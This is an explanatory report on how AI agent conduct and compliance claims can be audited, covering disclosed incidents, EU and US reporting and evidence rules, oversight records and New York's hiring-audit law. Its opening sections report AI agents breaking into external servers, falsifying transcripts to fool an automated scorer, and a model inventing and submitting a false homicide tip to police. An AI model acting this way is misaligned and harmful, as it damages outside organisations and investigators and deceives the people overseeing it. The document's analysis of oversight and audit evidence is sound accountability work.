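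OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the choice of address added to it. An operator that has broken into someone's system should telephone a named security contact, put the word "breach" and the date in the first line of the written notice, and ask for confirmation that a person has read it. OpenAI did offer supporting evidence, which the recipient needs to check the operator's account against its own server logs. OpenAI was also right to say only that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

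Anthropic had a smaller incident of the same kind. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

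The transcript leaves little doubt that the tip was false. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An investigator who had only the model's output would probably have missed this gap in the instructions. The gap doesn't excuse the invention, but it suggests a different fix than the output alone would.

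The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases had minimal impact and that the company notified every government agency involved. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Leaving out the names is reasonable in a public report, as long as the organisations themselves receive the details.

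### Whether the clocks would have started

The three reporting rules would have done little to speed up these notices. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, which these test agents were not. The Medicare breach and the false tip probably didn't meet SB 53's definition either, because they caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and that OpenAI never released the internal model behind most of the attack. But about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of them executed code on a Hugging Face server. If that model was already on the EU market, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that Article 55 didn't apply, although the agents used a test configuration with fewer safeguards. SB 53 does cover internal models, but whether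 it applied here would depend largely on whether falsifying transcripts to fool an automated scorer counted as deceiving the developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If the code's five-day limit did apply, it probably ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models might be involved, rather than from the break-in nine days earlier. A company that is slow to read its alerts therefore gets a later deadline. Regulators could reduce this advantage by asking for the date of the first alert as well as the date of discovery, and operators can record both without being asked.

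## Judging whether the evidence supports a claim of compliance

A company might tell customers and regulators that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. This leaves open which emails count, what an approval consists of, which period the statement covers and who recorded the approvals. If the company can settle these points after an auditor has found an unapproved email, it can choose definitions that make its statement true.

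### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao and colleagues therefore call a claim auditable only if someone specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim such as "our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the logs contain, because it specifies none of the four. Zhao and colleagues adapt this test from assurance engagements, in which an accountant first checks whether suitable criteria and evidence exist, then checks a company's statement against the agreed criteria.

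Their worked case is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", which they rewrite as follows:

| Element | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment needs a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
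| Actions and period | External emails with an attachment that the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, a log of permissions from an authorisation server, and a log of deliveries from the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | One of three verdicts: contradicted, supported or undecidable |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and one permission may cover several documents for the same recipient. A customer who read only the firm's statement would probably expect more, so a company should publish the full claim next to the short one.

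The auditor chooses the verdict like this:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. If the breach is a missing permission, the log of permissions must be complete for the time when someone could have given it.
- The claim is supported if the records cover every email in the period and each one complied.
- In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

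### The email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues invented the records as a teaching example and did not run an agent, so the case illustrates the method but does not test how well it works.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Only the configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address | The claim about March is undecidable |
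| B | Three logs that agree on the recipient and attachment of email tx-23's predecessor, tx-19, including a permission approved before delivery | This email complied |
| C | For email tx-23, a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery at the gateway, but no permission in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | For email tx-31, no permission in any surviving record, and an hour missing from the server's log | Undecidable for this email |
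| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

Buyers are often in state A, because an approval setting is easier for a vendor to show than records of actual emails.

In state D, the auditor can't report a violation, because the missing hour may have contained an approval. Zhao and colleagues want the lost log reported as a separate record-keeping failure. Otherwise, a company that expected a bad verdict would have a reason to lose the log.

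The fourth email in state E may have come from a person using the agent's account, but this doesn't affect the overall verdict, because tx-23 alone contradicts the claim. Without tx-23, the auditor could not judge the claim until they had matched every delivery in March to a permission.

### Why a click is not an authorisation

The agent's log for tx-23 contains the user's name, the time of the click, the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. It is still reasonable to call the email unauthorised, because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. A fault that lets an agent send unapproved emails could also make it record a click that never happened. For a similar reason, companies have one person approve a payment and another make it.

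It is also unclear what the click covered, because the user may have confirmed an earlier draft before the agent attached a different file. A permission from the authorisation server includes the file's fingerprint, so the gateway can compare it with the file it is about to deliver. Zhao and colleagues cite a September 2026 draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft requires software to tie them to a permission from the server.

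The verdict still depends on the firm's own policy. If P-7 had required only a click in the chat window, the missing permission would not have been a violation. A company with a strict policy can therefore get a worse verdict than a competitor with a lax one for the same conduct, so anyone comparing the two needs to read both policies first. The verdict also doesn't show that the user didn't want to send tx-23, or establish who is legally responsible for it.

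The firm could prevent such cases by having the gateway check for a permission before it delivers an email. Zhao and colleagues prefer permissions that cover a defined batch of actions to a confirmation for each action, because people who confirm every action may start to do so without thinking. They have not tested whether auditors who use their method reach better verdicts. To test this, they propose to plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

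### From company policy to the AI Act

A program can check whether two fingerprints match, but the AI Act uses terms such as "appropriate" and "effectively", which someone has to interpret. Technical records can still settle part of each duty:

| Duty | What technical records can show | What remains a judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Which events the system logs, whether entries have changed since a checkpoint, and how long the company kept them | Whether the chosen events make the system traceable enough for its purpose |
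| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Who approved what and when, what the screen displayed, how often people overruled the system, and whether the stop function worked | Whether those people understood the output and had the competence and authority to reject it |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Test results for each version and group, and error rates in use | Whether the accuracy is appropriate and the tests resemble real use |
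| Risk management (Article 9) | Dated risk assessments, tests, countermeasures and approvals | Whether the provider found the foreseeable risks and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | Which instructions the deployer received and when | Whether a deployer could interpret and use the output properly with their help |
| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | Alerts, reviews, and the time between an alert and a response | Whether the company monitored the right things and responded adequately |

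It helps to split a legal claim into a factual claim and a judgment. For "The hiring agent is accurate enough", the factual claim might be that the pass rates of men and women in a certain test differed by less than 3 percentage points. The judgment would be that a 3-point difference is acceptable and that the test applicants resemble real ones. An auditor can give the factual claim one of the three verdicts. The file should contain the reasons for the judgment and the name of the person who made it.

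A correct test result can support a weaker claim than it appears to. Zhao and colleagues reran a benchmark of rules that flag agents with more access than their task needs. The benchmark contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. A combination of five rules scored 0.654 overall, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on the individual sources. A rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601 overall and did slightly better than the combination on two sources. On the source where the combination did best, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so the combination's high score there mostly reflected how the data was built. A provider that makes a claim about accuracy should report results for each source and compare them with those of a trivial rule.

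### What an approval shows about human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A log of approvals can help show compliance, but as Beshane notes, logging doesn't satisfy the oversight duty by itself.

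The recruiters accepted 498 of the agent's last 500 recommendations. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one case in 250, attentive recruiters would overrule it about twice, but if it makes one in every ten cases, they should have overruled it about 50 times. The log would look the same at either error rate, so the acceptance rate alone can't show whether the recruiters were paying attention.

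The employer could ask another recruiter to review 100 of the accepted cases without seeing the agent's scores. If that recruiter finds no mistakes and the review is reliable, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the accepted cases are wrong. But an excellent agent would produce this result even if the original recruiters were inattentive, so the result does not show that they checked its work carefully.

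The employer could test recruiters' attention directly by adding invented applications with obviously wrong scores to the queue. If recruiters correct 27 out of 30, their true detection rate is probably between 73% and 98%. If they correct 12, it is probably between 23% and 59%, and the approvals in the log are weak evidence of careful review. The recruiters should know that such tests take place, and no real applicant should lose a place because of them. Even a good result shows only that recruiters notice obvious errors, and they might all still miss a subtle bias against part-time workers.

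Working conditions are evidence too. If one recruiter must review 900 applications in an eight-hour day, each gets 32 seconds, which is too little for a careful review even if every approval is logged. The employer should keep staffing plans and training records with the audit trail, along with records of any time a manager reversed a recruiter's decision to overrule the agent. Frequent reversals would suggest that recruiters lack real authority.

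The stop function is easier to test. The firm can trigger it during a realistic task and use both the gateway's record and the agent's log to measure the time until the agent's last action. The test should include tasks the agent has delegated to other agents, since these may keep running.

Racioppi's gateway design, Mandato, would improve the record of who allowed an agent to act alone. The responsible person signs a mandate stating which actions the agent may perform automatically, which need a person's confirmation, and which are forbidden. When an action needs confirmation, the reviewer sees it next to the relevant clause of the mandate. In the hiring example, the signed mandate would show that the manager decided to allow unreviewed rejections, but not whether that decision was sensible. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm actions and how often they abandon the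 task, but has reported no results.

### Who judges compliance

The provider is usually the first to judge the evidence. It carries out or arranges the conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies and takes responsibility for it. This gives the provider the best access to the evidence and the strongest interest in a finding of compliance.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess systems or products. The provider of a biometric system can generally choose self-assessment only if it has followed harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications in full. For AI in products such as medical devices, product law determines whether a notified body is involved. The body can examine the documentation and run its own tests, but its certificate covers only the system it assessed. A certificate lasts at most four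 years for an Annex III system and five for a regulated product, unless the body renews it.

Market surveillance authorities can investigate a system after its release, even if it has a certificate. They can demand documents and require the provider to correct or withdraw the system. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess conformity and their other checks were insufficient. A company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). So a company that can prove only that its log hasn't changed since a checkpoint shouldn't tell the authority that the log is complete.

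Courts can review the authorities' decisions and hear claims from people the system has harmed. An auditor may conclude that compliance is "undecidable", but a court has to decide the case, and the burden of proof determines who loses if evidence is missing. In EU discrimination law, once a rejected applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. An employer without usable records may therefore be worse off than one with imperfect records.

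The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar effect. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence about an injury or certain other damage and the company does not, the court presumes the product was defective. The company can rebut this presumption, and a log would make that much easier.

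### The legal effect of timestamps, ledgers and certified logs

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services, bars courts from rejecting a timestamp as evidence merely because it is electronic or not qualified. Qualified timestamps come from providers under state supervision, and courts presume that their date and time are accurate and that the stamped data haven't changed since. Racioppi points out that a company's checkpoints gain this presumption of integrity if they carry qualified timestamps.

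A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption for qualified electronic ledgers, covering the order and integrity of their entries. One or more qualified providers must create and manage such a ledger, so an ordinary public blockchain does not get the presumption. A company that wants to rely on it should check the EU's official lists of trusted providers to confirm that its provider is qualified for ledgers, not just for timestamps or signatures.

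These presumptions matter in a dispute over whether someone altered a record, but they don't help show that the record was true when the harness wrote it.

American federal courts also separate authenticity from reliability. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system generated a record and produces accurate results, so nobody has to appear in court just to authenticate it. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of electronic data, which the certifier usually checks by comparing hashes. The certificate establishes that the log is what the company says it is, but the other side can still argue that the log is wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, stresses that a certificate doesn't assure reliability.

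A manager's written reason for an approval is also a person's statement, so it may need an exception to the hearsay rule. The usual exception covers records that a business makes routinely and at about the time of the event. An entry made on the day of the approval fits this exception much better than an explanation the manager wrote after a complaint.

A company might ask an AI model to read 50,000 log entries and report whether the agent followed the policy. If an expert witness relies on the report, Rule 702 requires the company to show that the method is reliable. The rules are less clear if an ordinary employee presents the report. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

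A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. The committee prepared a revised version that would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, and planned to discuss it with specialists in the autumn. Under its draft note, judges would consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted" and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Good logs would therefore help show that an AI system's conclusion is reliable. But Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away, and according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

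The committee also has a draft rule on evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI, which could include a forged log. The party that alleges a forgery would first have to present evidence of it. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, and an outside checkpoint would help them do so. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with the issue.

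A party can also authenticate ordinary logs under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that made them and showing that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo to the committee that considered repealing this rule. The memo warned that repeal could affect "simple machine-generated evidence", which presumably includes most log entries.

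### Whether detailed logging rules help

The main argument for detailed rules is that they make claims checkable. Zhao and colleagues want official guidance to include the second writers they recommend, and *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes adding records of how people and the system work together. If every provider had to record the text a person approved, no provider could save money by leaving it out.

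Critics can reply that companies will produce whatever the rule lists, whether or not it is informative. Reviewers may soon fill a required "reason" field with "reviewed, OK" thousands of times. Keeping detailed records of oversight also means monitoring the employees who do the reviews, and logs of applicants' data can leak. A fixed list may also go out of date. A rule written in 2023 would probably have covered a chatbot's prompts and answers but not one agent's delegation of a task to another.

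There is little direct evidence on logging rules, but researchers have studied a related law in New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment, for example if its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does this, and outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give its score. Whether the employers complied is therefore undecidable in much the same way as the email in state D, and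 a record of how recruiters used the scores would help to settle it.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. An audit that reveals unequal results can help someone sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit may cost the employer far more than the penalty for having no audit.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits from 44 published reports. The audits compare groups by an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

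The ratios are often uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the ratio could be anywhere between these limits:

```
none of the 50 selected:  (40 / 150) / 0.5 = 0.53
all of the 50 selected:   (90 / 150) / 0.5 = 1.20
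```

By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. The method deliberately makes an extreme assumption about applicants whose group is unknown. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

Some of the audits complied with the law but revealed almost nothing. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. A few auditors used test data with randomly generated scores. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias. Gerchick and colleagues cite the concern that such audits can become "audit washing", making a system look better than the evidence warrants.

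Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

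Local Law 144 partly supports the critics, because it produced many documents of little value. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law's rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect, how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the results. That vagueness is a reason to make the rules more specific, at least about evidence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of all audits and a version number for each tool, partly because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. None of these studies could establish whether the law reduced discrimination.

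A short list of required fields, based on the claims people most need to check, seems better than a vague duty or a long list. For hiring, the list could include the version, the score, the person who made the final decision and what that person saw. An authority would also need to compare some of the entries with independent records.

The AI Act avoids two of New York's problems. A system that is intended for recruitment and profiles applicants is high-risk regardless of how much weight recruiters give its scores. Authorities can also investigate without a complaint, though they will need enough technical staff.
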